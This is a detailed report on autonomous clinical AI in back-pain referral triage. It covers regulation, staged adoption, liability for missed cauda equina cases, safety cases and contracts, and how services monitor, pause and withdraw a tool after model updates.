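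The federation's recommendations followed in December. *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reports that they cover tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. Landi's outlet, Fierce Healthcare, describes them as a push for doctor-level standards. The recommendations are not binding until state boards adopt them.

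The American Medical Association takes a similar position. In its October 2026 framework for agentic AI (software that carries out tasks as well as advising on them), the association says that AI must not be given clinical authority without evidence to justify it, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*.

A doctor-level standard could copy the licensing of physicians, as one of the models in Utah's slides does. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would keep its power to enforce the rules. The residency is the most useful part because it makes independence depend on supervised work with real patients. Any licence should cover one intended use rather than medicine in general, because a good record in renewing naproxen is no evidence that software can triage back pain.

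### The arguments for and against autonomy

The case for autonomy starts with patients who aren't seeing a clinician. When Flok's pilot began in Cambridgeshire, patients were waiting 18 weeks. In Utah, according to Doctronic's proposal, all but five counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a JAMA Health Forum commentary, also presents the Utah pilot as a response to shortages and cost. A patient may have no clinical contact during an 18-week wait, so weekly in-app questions about bladder symptoms could catch an emergency that would otherwise be missed.

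Supporters can also point to the evidence that reviewers sometimes make a good model's decisions worse, and add that checking takes hours that physiotherapists could spend treating patients.

Opponents reply that some information is only available in person. A physiotherapist who suspects cauda equina syndrome can test sensation, reflexes and leg strength, while an app relies on the patient's answers. The same problem arises in ordinary treatment. Nguyen, in *The ghost in the consultation room*, describes an office worker whose ChatGPT plan for back pain follows the evidence but does not suit her, because it leaves out how she guards her back, her fear of ending up disabled like her father, and a deadline that leaves her ten minutes a day. Nguyen is a physiotherapist who founded an AI documentation company, and the example is an illustration, not data. The objection also applies to telephone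 care, which many services accept, although a clinician on the telephone can at least hear hesitation and ask again.

Some patients may also be unable to use autonomous care because they lack a smartphone, good English or a private place to talk about incontinence, and studies tend to leave these patients out. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a trial of a diagnostic chatbot in 100 urgent-care patients, all of whom spoke English, used a computer and had a single main complaint. Clinic staff had already judged that none needed emergency care.

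Perhaps the most serious objection is that nobody may notice a mistake. If an app wrongly reassures a patient, the patient will probably turn up at a hospital, and the app's maker may never hear about it. A mistake can also affect more people than one physiotherapist's patients, because software that misreads an abbreviation does so for every patient whose letter contains it.

The argument that autonomous tools improve access is convincing where patients would otherwise wait a long time and the clinicians' freed time goes back into care. It is much weaker where a service could see patients promptly and wants the software to cut staff. Most of the objections are reasons to restrict which patients an autonomous tool handles rather than to rule it out for everyone.

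### A staged route for the referral tool

The hub could begin by letting the tool raise a letter's urgency on its own. If an emergency letter arrived after the triage desk closed for the weekend, the tool could alert the on-call clinician at once. A false alarm would mean a ten-minute call. This would shorten the delay for the patients in most danger, though it would not save reading time.

Settling routine letters would save time, and it needs much tighter limits. The hub could allow it only when all of these are true:

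- The GP has used a form that asks directly about bladder, bowel, saddle numbness and leg weakness, and has answered "no" to each.
- The patient is an adult with no past cancer, recent injury, fever or spinal surgery.
- The tool has labelled the letter "routine" on every run, and a separate text search has found no warning words.
- The patient has answered the same questions by text message, with no "yes".

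A physiotherapist would handle every other letter, including those of patients who ask for a person, have no mobile phone or do not reply within a day. Each message would also list the symptoms that need emergency care and give a number to call.

Exclusion rules like these can make a service safer, even though they can make a study misleading. In one evaluation, an autonomous primary care system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters where its confidence was high and 87.0% of the rest. Sivanathan and colleagues criticise the evaluation because the 96.3% figure covers only the high-confidence cases. The criticism is fair if anyone applies that figure to all patients, but the same filter is sensible in a working service as long as a clinician sees everyone it excludes.

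The hub could then follow Utah's three stages, with different numbers.

| Stage | Doctronic's agreement with Utah | Back-pain letters at the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician checks before the tool acts | First 250 patients | Every letter, for about a year |
| Clinician checks afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Every letter the tool settles, by the next working day, for six months |
| Clinician audits a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of settled letters, plus a search of hospital records for all of them |

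Utah's 250 patients would be far too few here. The hub receives that many letters in little more than a day, and fewer than two of them would involve a dangerous condition. In ten months it would see about 300 patients with such conditions. If the rules held back every one of these patients whose letter or answers contained a warning sign, the hub could be fairly confident that the rules let through no more than about 1% of such cases. The second stage saves no time, but it tests the bookings and text messages in live use. It adds little risk, because a routine appointment is weeks away and a physiotherapist reads the letter within a day.

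Suppose 40% of letters, or 80 a day, eventually qualify. At three minutes each, the hub would save 1,000 hours of reading a year and spend 100 of them on the audit. If one in 1,000 of these patients still had a dangerous condition, 20 people a year would be affected. Their letters and answers would contain no warning signs, so the check that the hub gives up, in which a physiotherapist only rereads the letter, would also miss nearly all of them.

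The remaining 900 hours would be enough for 5,400 ten-minute calls to patients on the waiting list, starting with older people and those whose pain is getting worse. Some of the 20 might mention a new symptom on these calls. The hub should agree to this use of the time before it lets the tool act alone, because if managers take the hours as a saving, nobody will make the calls.

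## Deciding who is responsible for errors

Even with the review design described earlier, the hub would miss three or four dangerous conditions a year. It should decide who is responsible for those misses before it starts using the tool. A professional regulator can discipline a physiotherapist, a court can order a hospital or company to pay compensation, and an employer can make a manager responsible for telling the patient and fixing the fault. One error can lead to all three, with a different person or organisation responsible in each case.

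### What each party can know and control

Much of the argument about who should answer for harm turns on who could have prevented it.

| Party | What it can know | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapist | This letter, and what the patient says on the telephone | Whether to accept the label or call the patient |
| Employer | Local letters, workload, and how many errors its reviewers catch | The purchase, the time allowed per letter, and the off switch |
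| Product maker | Test results, and complaints from every customer | Instructions to the model, screen design, warnings and updates |
| Foundation-model company | How the model was trained and how it generally fails, but often not that anyone uses it to sort back pain | When to change or retire a version, and the terms of use |
| Regulator | What the maker submits, and reports from many sites | Whether a device may be sold, but not how one clinic uses it |

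*AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, in Medical Economics, quotes a speaker describing the American Medical Association's (AMA's) long-held view that whoever is best placed to manage the risk of poor AI performance should carry the liability. Under that principle, liability for the referral tool's errors would depend on the kind of error. Suppose a test on 300 dangerous letters costs £60,000. The maker is better placed to run it, because it can test once for all 50 of its customers, while 50 services testing separately would spend £3 million. But only the hub can discover that its reviewers tire after 40 letters, and only the physiotherapist can telephone a patient the same day.

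### Professional rules in musculoskeletal care

The bodies that guide physiotherapists mostly leave responsibility with the clinician. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's principles state that physiotherapists "remain accountable for care decisions, even when they are supported by AI", and should use only tools that fit their competence. *AI in Physiotherapy Practice*, from New Zealand's regulator, the Physiotherapy Board, similarly states that responsibility "cannot be 'outsourced' to an AI tool", any more than to a textbook or another practitioner. The board also makes physiotherapists responsible for entering the right information into the tool, but accepts that where responsibility lies probably depends on context.

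The Australian Physiotherapy Association has a similar rule, and two signed articles on its website discuss what it involves. In *Accountability in the age of information*, Russell argues that technology often increases a clinician's responsibility, because the clinician has to justify a decision influenced by a system they may not fully understand. Russell also describes a shared safety net in which developers are responsible for accuracy and security, organisations for governance and training, and regulators for minimum standards. In *How should AI be used in physiotherapy?*, Haynes, a physiotherapist who also builds digital tools for the profession, keeps final responsibility with the physiotherapist. Haynes worries, however, that note-taking tools that suggest what a clinician has left out may, over time, shape what clinicians notice.

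The general rules for doctors apply to orthopaedic surgeons. The UK's General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI, and the US Federation of State Medical Boards took a similar position in 2024. The American Physical Therapy Association's code of ethics has long made US physical therapists accountable for sound professional judgement, presumably including when they use software.

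These rules suit a tool that a physiotherapist chooses and can check, such as one that drafts leaflets. They fit less well when an employer imposes the tool, because the physiotherapist cannot see the maker's test results or decide how much time to spend on each letter. It is fair to hold the physiotherapist responsible for how they read the letter on the screen, but not for how often the tool misses something.

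The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's note on insurance comes closer to that division. It lists practitioners as possibly liable for judging whether a tool suits a patient, app developers for malfunctions, and manufacturers for safeguards such as the ability to spot red flags when no human is involved. Patients may also be liable if they don't follow instructions. The society calls this area of liability "emerging and not fully established". Its insurance policy does not specifically address AI, although the society considers AI use within the scope of physiotherapy.

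### The dispute between US doctors and makers

According to Vaidya, the US provider groups that asked the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers responsible argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The AMA published a liability framework the same month. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticises indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

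In November the association went further and called for legislation. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that it wants new laws to:

- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended;
- make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

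The policy also holds hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible when they require doctors to use a particular product and it causes harmful errors. In one of the AMA's examples, a plausible treatment recommendation is based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may be unable to check what information was used. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance.

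The makers' published replies are mostly about regulation, with less on compensation. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants evaluations to identify where a system performs reliably, where it does not, and which safeguards it needs, which a buyer would also want to know. The Chamber had also asked the FDA to count human review when rating a device's risk, but a maker that gets a lower rating because a clinician checks the output will find it easier to blame that clinician when the check fails.

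Developers also protect themselves by contract. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A referral company could include the same term in its licence. It could also argue, with some justification, that it can't stop a clinic from allowing eight seconds per letter.

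An AMA policy calls for clinical AI to operate within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. This creates a tension in the AMA's position, because AI makers can reply that whoever directs a tool should answer for how it is used.

The case for protecting clinicians from liability is strong when an employer imposes the tool and the doctor cannot see its inputs, but weak when the whole letter is on the screen and the reviewer has time to read it. Such protection on its own would also leave patients with a claim only against the developer, and the Alabama case shows that such a claim can fail. Any law that protects clinicians therefore also needs to make developers liable and require them to be insured.

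### Negligence and the employer's liability

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused harm by doing so. In England, under *Bolam* (1957), a clinician meets this standard if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same. Since *Bolitho* (1997), judges have been able to reject a common practice that does not stand up to logical scrutiny. US states use similar tests based on what a reasonable professional would do.

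The popularity of a tool is therefore a limited defence. Derek Angus, lead author of a 2025 JAMA summit report on AI, told reporters that "the tools that are most adopted have been least evaluated", according to the news outlet Medical Brief. A court could decide that relying on a widely used but untested tool was unreasonable. However, Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that reasonable practice may come to include AI, in which case a service might have to explain why it had no second automated check.

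Courts also compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which someone who skips a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Take the letter that mentions "some altered sensation, ?longstanding", and suppose that:

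- a telephone call costs the hub £10;
- one such letter in 200 concerns cauda equina syndrome;
- a call would prevent lasting injury in half of those cases;
- each injury costs £500,000.

Each call would then prevent harm worth £1,250 on average (1/200 × 1/2 × £500,000) and cost £10. English judges do not apply the formula mechanically, but they weigh the same factors. The hub would struggle to defend not calling, whatever label the tool had proposed.

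An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work (vicarious liability). It can also be liable for its own failings, such as buying an untested tool or giving reviewers too many letters to check. In *Darnley* (2018), a hospital receptionist wrongly told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours. He left and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court found that the hospital trust had breached its duty not to give patients misleading information about waiting times, and that it did not matter that the receptionist was not a clinician. A court might reason similarly if software gave a patient misleading advice that their back pain could wait, but none appears to have done so yet.

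A patient harmed in an English NHS hospital usually claims against the trust, and a state-backed scheme pays any compensation. The physiotherapist's savings are rarely at risk, but the error may put their registration at risk. Physiotherapists in private practice depend on their own insurance and should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers triage with a language model.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians who use AI

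Two US experiments suggest how lay people might view doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice. Participants were more lenient towards doctors who accepted advice to give standard care, but not towards those who rejected advice to give unusual care.

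In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 adults a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| Also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |

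Participants blamed the radiologist more for missing an abnormality when the AI had caught it. They blamed the radiologist slightly less when the AI missed it too than when no AI was used, but that difference could easily be chance. When the AI had caught a brain bleed, telling participants how often it raised false alarms cut the share who blamed the radiologist from 73% to 49%.

These were online surveys with no lawyers and no discussion among jurors, and in England a judge decides clinical negligence claims. They still suggest a side effect for the hub. If a physiotherapist overrides an "emergency" label and is wrong, the software's log will be damaging evidence, so a cautious physiotherapist may accept every such label and fill the urgent clinic with false alarms. A reasonable override would be easier to defend if the tool's measured false alarm rate were ready to show a court.

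### Product liability

Under European product liability law, a patient does not have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The EU's new directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It settles an old doubt by including software, and AI systems with it. For the referral tool, four of its rules matter most:

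- The supplier of a defective component can be liable as well as the product's maker, so a claim can reach the foundation-model company.
- A maker remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply a needed safety update.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. It can also do so when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.
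- A maker cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to a clinician's mistake or to a contract.

Because of the last rule, a licence like Alabama's would not defeat an injured patient's claim under the directive. Tools already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, though a substantially modified tool may count as a new product. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make AI-related negligence easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, so claims against clinics stay under national law.

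A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, so one wrong label does not prove a defect. A tool sold with an accurately stated miss rate of 1% will still miss some patients. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), patients sued over metal-on-metal hip replacements that shed debris. The English High Court did not accept that shedding debris was a defect in itself. It asked whether the hips were less safe than people were entitled to expect, partly by comparing them with other hip replacements, and the claims failed. Lawyers for the maker of a referral tool would probably want it compared in the same way with rival tools or with physiotherapists working alone.

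The UK still uses its 1987 Consumer Protection Act, which implemented the older EU directive. It is unclear whether software supplied over the internet counts as a "product" under that Act. The Law Commission for England and Wales began a review in 2025.

In the US, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Martin Hilbert, a University of California professor who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. One important defence for makers is the learned intermediary rule, which lets them meet their duty to warn by warning the clinician. That defence is much weaker when a tool interacts directly with patients. Since January 2026, a company or clinic in California that developed, modified or used an AI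 system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

FDA review can affect these claims too. Approval through the agency's most demanding route blocks many state-law claims against the maker, while clearance through the more common route generally does not. *Liability risks of ambient clinical workflows with artificial intelligence* (Gerke et al., 2025) points out that AI transcription tools get no such review, which leaves others to ensure they are safe. Some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

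Courts have yet to settle when following a well-tested tool is a reasonable excuse and when failing to use one is negligent. They also have yet to settle whether a miss can be a defect if the tool's error rate is within the advertised rate, and how to divide damages when the tool and its reviewer make the same mistake.

### A missed cauda equina referral

Suppose a GP's letter reaches the hub on a Monday with "numb down below since Saturday" in its fourth line. The tool proposes "routine" and quotes "pain easing with exercise" beside the label. The physiotherapist agrees, and the patient gets an appointment 11 weeks away. On Thursday the patient cannot pass urine and has emergency surgery, but still needs a catheter for life.

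| Party | Main exposure | What would make it worse | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | Negligence, for not sending the patient straight to hospital | No questions about bladder or bowel | A record of clear advice on when to seek emergency help |
| Physiotherapist | Professional discipline; negligence, usually paid for by the employer | Never opening the letter | A recorded judgement and enough time to make it |
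| Employer | Liability for the physiotherapist's negligence and its own | Eighty letters in a two-hour session | Local tests, planted errors and a workload limit |
| Product maker | Product liability; negligence in design or warnings | Earlier complaints about "numb down below" | Evidence from a large test, and a clear warning |
| Foundation-model company | Component liability in the EU; elsewhere, an uncertain claim | An unannounced change that made the model worse | Proof that the maker's own instructions caused the miss |
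| Regulator | Little liability in practice; political criticism | Ignoring a pattern of reports | Having acted on earlier reports |

The physiotherapist is in a difficult position because the letter contained the warning, and few colleagues would call that letter routine. The tool's agreement does little to excuse them. If the letter had used the vaguer phrase "some altered sensation", the case against the physiotherapist would depend on whether a responsible colleague would have telephoned.

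Each defendant might argue that the other's mistake caused the harm. Under the hub's review design, a correct answer from either the tool or the physiotherapist would have sent the patient to hospital, so both errors are causes. In a service where the physiotherapist simply sees "routine" and clicks "agree", the tool's maker can say that a competent reviewer would have caught the error, and the employer can say that the label misled the reviewer.

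The patient also has to prove that faster care would have made a difference. English courts ask whether this was more likely than not. If prompt surgery on Monday would have given the patient a 60% chance of keeping bladder control, the patient can receive full compensation for losing it. If the chance was 40%, the patient receives nothing for that loss. Courts in some US states would instead award compensation in proportion to the lost chance. When each symptom began could affect the result more than anything about the AI.

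Suppose the compensation is £1 million and a court holds the employer 60% responsible and the maker 40%. The patient can usually collect the full amount from either, and the two then divide the cost in those proportions unless a contract changes the split. If the contract caps the maker's liability to the hub at one year's fees of £50,000, the hub's side pays £950,000 instead of £600,000. If the hub has agreed to indemnify the maker against patients' claims, it may pay the full £1 million.

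### What to settle before the tool goes live

Establishing accountability is the first step in the AMA's guidance for health systems, before writing policies or evaluating vendors. One named person at the hub should approve the tool in writing and have the power to refuse it. That person shouldn't be the manager whose budget depends on the savings.

In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 gives the approver something specific to sign. As well as appointing a clinical safety officer, the hub must keep a hazard log and a safety case, and a matching standard, DCB0129, requires the same of the maker. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. One entry in the hub's log might read:

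| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Tool labels a letter describing saddle numbness "routine" |
| Possible harm | Permanent loss of bladder control |
| Causes | Unusual wording, a poor scan, or a change of model |
| Controls | Judgement recorded before the label appears; text search for warning words; 40-letter limit |
| Evidence | Results on 300 dangerous letters; reviewers' catch rate on planted errors |
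| Remaining risk | Three or four missed patients a year, accepted by the named approver |

Writing the last line is uncomfortable, but it forces someone to decide whether the number is acceptable. The approver should compare that number with the number the hub misses without the tool.

US hospitals have no direct equivalent. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. A US clinic could still adopt the hazard log, which takes a clinician little more than a few afternoons.

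The contract with the maker should cover at least these points:

- The maker gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model or its instructions, and the hub can stay on the old version while it tests the new one.
- The maker tells the hub promptly about serious errors at other customers' sites.
- The hub does not indemnify the maker for faults in the product, and any cap on the maker's liability is high enough to cover a serious injury.
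- The maker proves that it carries insurance to match.
- The hub can get its logs in a usable form, and can leave without losing them.

A small service may not be able to negotiate all of this alone, so it should buy through a larger body where it can. If a maker insists on an indemnity, the service should show the clause to its insurer before signing.

For each letter, the software should store the text exactly as the tool received it, the product and model versions, and the label with any quotation shown. It should also store the physiotherapist's first decision, the final decision, the time of each, and the reason for any change. Running the letter through the tool again later cannot replace this record, because the model may give a different answer. The EU's AI Act will require organisations using high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. That is far too short, because patients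 in England generally have three years to sue from when they learn of the injury, and the new EU directive allows some claims for up to 25 years. The hub should keep the log for as long as it keeps the patient's health record.

Patients should also know about the tool. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy wants services to get informed consent before using AI in someone's care, and to let patients decline where possible without losing access. New Zealand's Physiotherapy Board requires consent, documented in the notes, before a physiotherapist uses generative AI to record a consultation. Russell adds that clinicians should seek consent in plain language and revisit it over time. In the US, Texas requires practitioners to disclose their use of AI in diagnosis. California requires a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed professional has reviewed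 them.

Consent is hard to get before triage because the letter arrives before the hub has spoken to the patient, and waiting for a reply could delay emergency care. The GP's referral form could explain that software helps to sort letters and that a physiotherapist reads every one, with a box to tick for patients who object. A physiotherapist would then triage those patients' letters without the tool, on the same day as everyone else's. If the hub later wants the tool to triage some letters without a physiotherapist, it would first have to change the form, which would no longer be accurate. It would also need legal advice, because EU and UK data protection law restricts the use of health data to make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement.

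## Monitoring a tool after adoption and withdrawing it

When the hub's approver signs the safety case, the test results apply to the tool as it is that day. Six months later, the model, the letters it receives and the physiotherapists' habits may all have changed, even if the product name has not. Any of these changes can cause performance drift.

### Why an approval expires

The most sudden changes come from the companies that supply the tool. The foundation-model company updates and retires versions on its own timetable, and the product maker rewrites the model's instructions or the search step. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospitals may not know when this happens. Features also change. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the US Department of Veterans Affairs Office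 of Inspector General (VA OIG), describes two general chat tools that staff had for work with patient information. Neither could search the web when the inspectors reviewed them, but one has since gained that ability, which could change its answer to any question about current guidelines.

Referral letters change more slowly. A new clinic may start referring patients, or GPs may begin drafting their letters with AI. The AI-drafted letters could be longer and tidier, and some might include "no red flags" whether or not the GP asked about them.

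Older AI tools tend to get worse predictably, because developers train them for one task on one group of patients, and real patients gradually become less like that group. Kellogg and colleagues argue that hospitals can't assume the same of language models, which never learned from a particular hospital's patients. Their performance varies with the instructions they are given, new medical knowledge and the setting, often unpredictably, so a service can't estimate when its tool will need retesting and has to test on a schedule.

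Results can also change because staff work differently, even if the tool stays the same. Suppose the tool misses five dangerous letters a year. If reviewers catch 90% of those misses, one patient is missed every two years. If reviewers come to trust the tool and catch only 60%, two patients a year are missed.

### Why a pass on one version is weak evidence for the next

A new version can have the same score as the old one and make different mistakes. Suppose each version misses 15 of 300 dangerous letters, but only five of the missed letters are the same. Both have a sensitivity of 95%, yet the new version misses ten letters that the old one caught. If all ten use the phrase "numb down below", the update has introduced a dangerous fault without changing the overall score.

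*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, measures this with a simple statistic:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t gives for request x, so D is the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions. In the example, 20 of 300 labels changed, so D is 6.7%. A change may be an improvement, so someone should read the letters whose labels changed. The service should also run the old version twice to see how many labels change by chance. D doesn't detect a new error in the summary if the label stays the same, so clinicians still have to score the text.

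*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check of Claude models on coding tasks, which found several faults that appeared when the version changed. For example, one newer model wrapped its output in extra data. A similar change could stop a booking system from reading the word "emergency", even if the model had judged the letter correctly. Another model passed every test of one function on one day and failed a test the next day. The paper suggests that the supplier may have changed the model without announcing it, though randomness could also explain the result. The check was too small, and too far from clinical work, to show how often updates cause harm.

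### A monitoring routine

According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA's discussion paper outlines three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmark tests against preset thresholds, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. A back-pain service could turn these into five checks.

| Check | When | What it can find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
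| Rerun a fixed set of old letters | Monthly and after every update | Changes in the model or its instructions | Changes in the letters that GPs send |
| Have a clinician review 50 random recent letters | Monthly | Common faults, such as invented symptoms or bad scans | Rare missed emergencies |
| Count overrides and complaints | Weekly | Disagreements between staff and the tool | Mistakes that both make |
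| Search hospital records for red-flag diagnoses | Quarterly | Missed patients whom nobody reported | Patients who do not yet have a diagnosis |
| Investigate incidents and near misses | As they happen | How an error got past the reviewer | Errors that nobody recognises |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning the fixed set of cases automatically whenever the model, the instructions, the search ranking or the underlying documents change. It also recommends including failures that have already occurred, so the service should add every emergency that the tool misses. *RADE* recommends a second set of fresh cases, which would show whether the tool can handle the way GPs write now.

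The random sample is useful for finding common errors. If 5% of summaries contain an invented symptom, a sample of 50 letters has a 92% chance of including at least one. But if the tool misses an emergency in 15 of every 10,000 letters, a year's sample of 600 would contain only about one such miss.

Overrides are harder to interpret, because a falling override rate could mean that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped checking. The planted errors described earlier can help show which. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also recommends tracking results by hospital and patient group, because a system can remain accurate overall while getting worse in one place.

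Kellogg and colleagues suggest pooling error reports from every task that relies on the same ability of a model. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model for three kinds of summary, all of which occasionally omit information. The hospital has to combine the reports to see that the omissions occur in very long records. A physiotherapy service that uses one model for notes and referrals could keep a single error log for both. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring, and referral triage is one of those uses.

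Reporting an error should take staff a few seconds. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, suggest a "thumbs down" button for strange outputs and an AI flag in the hospital's existing incident system. They want near misses recorded too, because these are more common than injuries and can reveal a fault before it harms anyone. In the UK, staff can also report faults in medical devices, including software, to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme.

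### How long it takes to notice a fall in sensitivity

Suppose three services share the referral tool and together receive 10,000 letters a year, of which 100 (1%) describe a dangerous condition. The tool misses five of these a year. An update then lowers its sensitivity from 95% to 85%, so it misses 15 a year.

The services could wait to detect the problem from incidents. When the true average is five misses a year, ten or more will occur by chance in only about 3% of years, so ten misses in the past 12 months is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. After the update, the average 12-month total rises from five towards 15, reaching ten after six months.

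That assumes somebody learns of every miss immediately. If staff hear about only one miss in three, the known misses rise from fewer than two a year to five. An alarm set at five known misses in 12 months would have a similar false alarm rate, but the average count takes the full year to reach five. Diagnosing patients and tracing the misses back to their referrals adds three months, so the delay is about 15 months. Chance could make the delay much shorter or longer.

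In the hub's review design, physiotherapists record their own judgement before they see the label, so most of the tool's misses would show up as disagreements the same day. The delay would then be closer to six months. A service where reviewers see the label first and usually click "agree" would lose much of this advantage.

A fixed test set detects the change much faster, because each run can include 100 dangerous letters, as many as the three services receive in a year. The tool would miss about five of them before the update and 15 afterwards. If the alarm is set at ten misses, the first monthly run after the update has about a 94% chance of triggering it. With 300 letters, the update would raise the expected misses from 15 to 45, and an alarm set at 25 would be almost certain to go off.

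| Method | Typical delay | Extra patients the tool misses by then |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, with one miss in three known | 15 months | 12 or 13 |
| Every miss known immediately | 6 months | 5 |
| Monthly run of a fixed set | 2 weeks | Fewer than 1 |
| Run of the fixed set before an update goes live | None | None |

The last row is possible only if the maker announces updates and lets the services test them first. If the maker won't, the services could run the set weekly or even nightly. Innolitics proposed nightly tests to the FDA in 2024 to catch a cloud company changing a model without notice.

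A fixed set can't reveal a fall caused by new kinds of letter, such as the out-of-hours clinic's abbreviated notes.

### Setting the figures that pause the tool

The service should set its pause rules before the tool goes live. Once managers have given the saved hours to other work, they have a reason to explain away a bad result. For the three services, with a test set of 300 dangerous letters, the rules might be:

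| Signal | Investigate within a week | Pause at once |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on the test set (normally 15) | 20 to 24 | 25 or more |
| Missed emergencies in the past 12 months (normally five) | 10 to 14 | 15 or more |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Fewer than 65% | Fewer than 50% |
| Serious harm after the tool and the reviewer both chose "routine" | A near miss of this kind | Any case |
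| Change to the model or instructions | Announced and already tested | Unannounced, until the tool passes the test set |

The exact numbers matter less than having someone with the authority to act on them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating each update as a formal change, with criteria set in advance, written approval and the ability to suspend the system or return to the previous version. A service can go back only while the foundation-model company still runs the old version, so it also needs a way to work without the tool.

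Pausing the tool is easy where a physiotherapist still reads every letter, because this removes only the second reader. It is harder at the hub if the tool settles 80 letters a day on its own, because someone has to find four hours to read them on the morning it stops. Kellogg and colleagues warn that loss of skill can also make it difficult to take a model offline, and recommend requiring staff to practise important tasks regularly without AI. The hub's tool-free sessions would provide this practice, and the hub could occasionally extend one to a whole day to check that the rota leaves enough time for the reading.

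After a tool is paused, clinicians need to reread the letters it has handled since the last test it passed. The three services produce about 830 letters a month, which would take 42 hours to reread at three minutes each. If the fault had gone unnoticed for 15 months, clinicians would have 12,500 letters to reread, which would take 625 hours, and some patients' letters would be reread too late to help them.

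The service should permanently withdraw the tool if the maker can't explain a failure, or if triage with the tool is no longer better or faster than triage without it. The service should then save the logs, correct the referral form and tell GPs.

### What hospitals monitor now

The best figures on monitoring are for predictive AI, which calculates risks instead of writing text. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of US hospitals in which 79% of those using predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some models after adoption. Only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and 18% of respondents didn't know. "Evaluated or monitored" could mean one check in the first month, so regular monitoring is probably less common than these figures suggest.

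*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the rate in 2024. Of those hospitals, 85% had tools from third-party developers, so an outside company often controls the updates. The article does not report how many hospitals monitored the tools.

The VA inspection found that staff had shared 135 prompts in an internal library, 79 of them clinical, but the VA could not measure how often staff used the chat tools in patient care. It had no incident category for AI and no label for notes written with AI, so, according to VA OIG, it could not readily detect patterns of error. The VA required testing and human oversight for a separate note-taking tool with similar functions, but not for the chat tools, which its leaders compared to search engines. After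 the inspectors warned it in January 2026, the VA began working to add AI events to its incident system.

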